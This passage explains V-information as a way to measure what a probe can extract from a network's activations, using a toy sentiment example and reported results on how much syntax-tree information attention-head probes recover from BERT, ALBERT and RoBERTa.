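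*V-information* measures what such a probe can extract, where V is the set of functions the component could compute. It is the uncertainty that remains when the best function in V predicts without the activation vector, minus the uncertainty that remains when the best function predicts with it. If the four kinds of review are equally common, sentiment has 1 bit of uncertainty. The best logistic regression on (x₁, x₂) gives every review a 50% chance of being favourable, so the V-information for linear probes is 0 bits. If V includes functions of the product x₁x₂, the V-information is 1 bit. Once the network has written the product to the third axis, it is 1 bit for linear probes too. Whether sentiment was available before that step therefore depends on which component was going to read it.

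Pimentel and colleagues used this approach to study syntax. They estimated that an English sentence contains 31.2 bits of information about its syntax tree, which records which words depend on which. An attention-head probe extracted up to 28.0 bits from the language model BERT, 27.7 from ALBERT and 25.5 from RoBERTa, but far less from an untrained network. A more restricted probe, which had to apply the same matrix to both words in a pair, extracted at most 23 bits. Earlier studies with probes of that type had therefore underestimated what attention heads could use.

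The method works best for the next component, because all the remaining layers together can compute so much that an equally powerful probe could again compute the property itself. Other compromises don't depend on a particular component. Some researchers report a probe's accuracy at every level of complexity, and others penalize a probe for the length of its description. Neither practice identifies the level of complexity beyond which the probe is computing the property rather than recovering what the network itself can read.

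Even a well-matched probe measures only what a component *could* use. When Pimentel and colleagues replaced their probe with BERT's own trained attention heads, no head produced attention weights that closely resembled a syntax tree. Different heads may follow different dependencies, or the heads may leave most of the available syntactic information unused.
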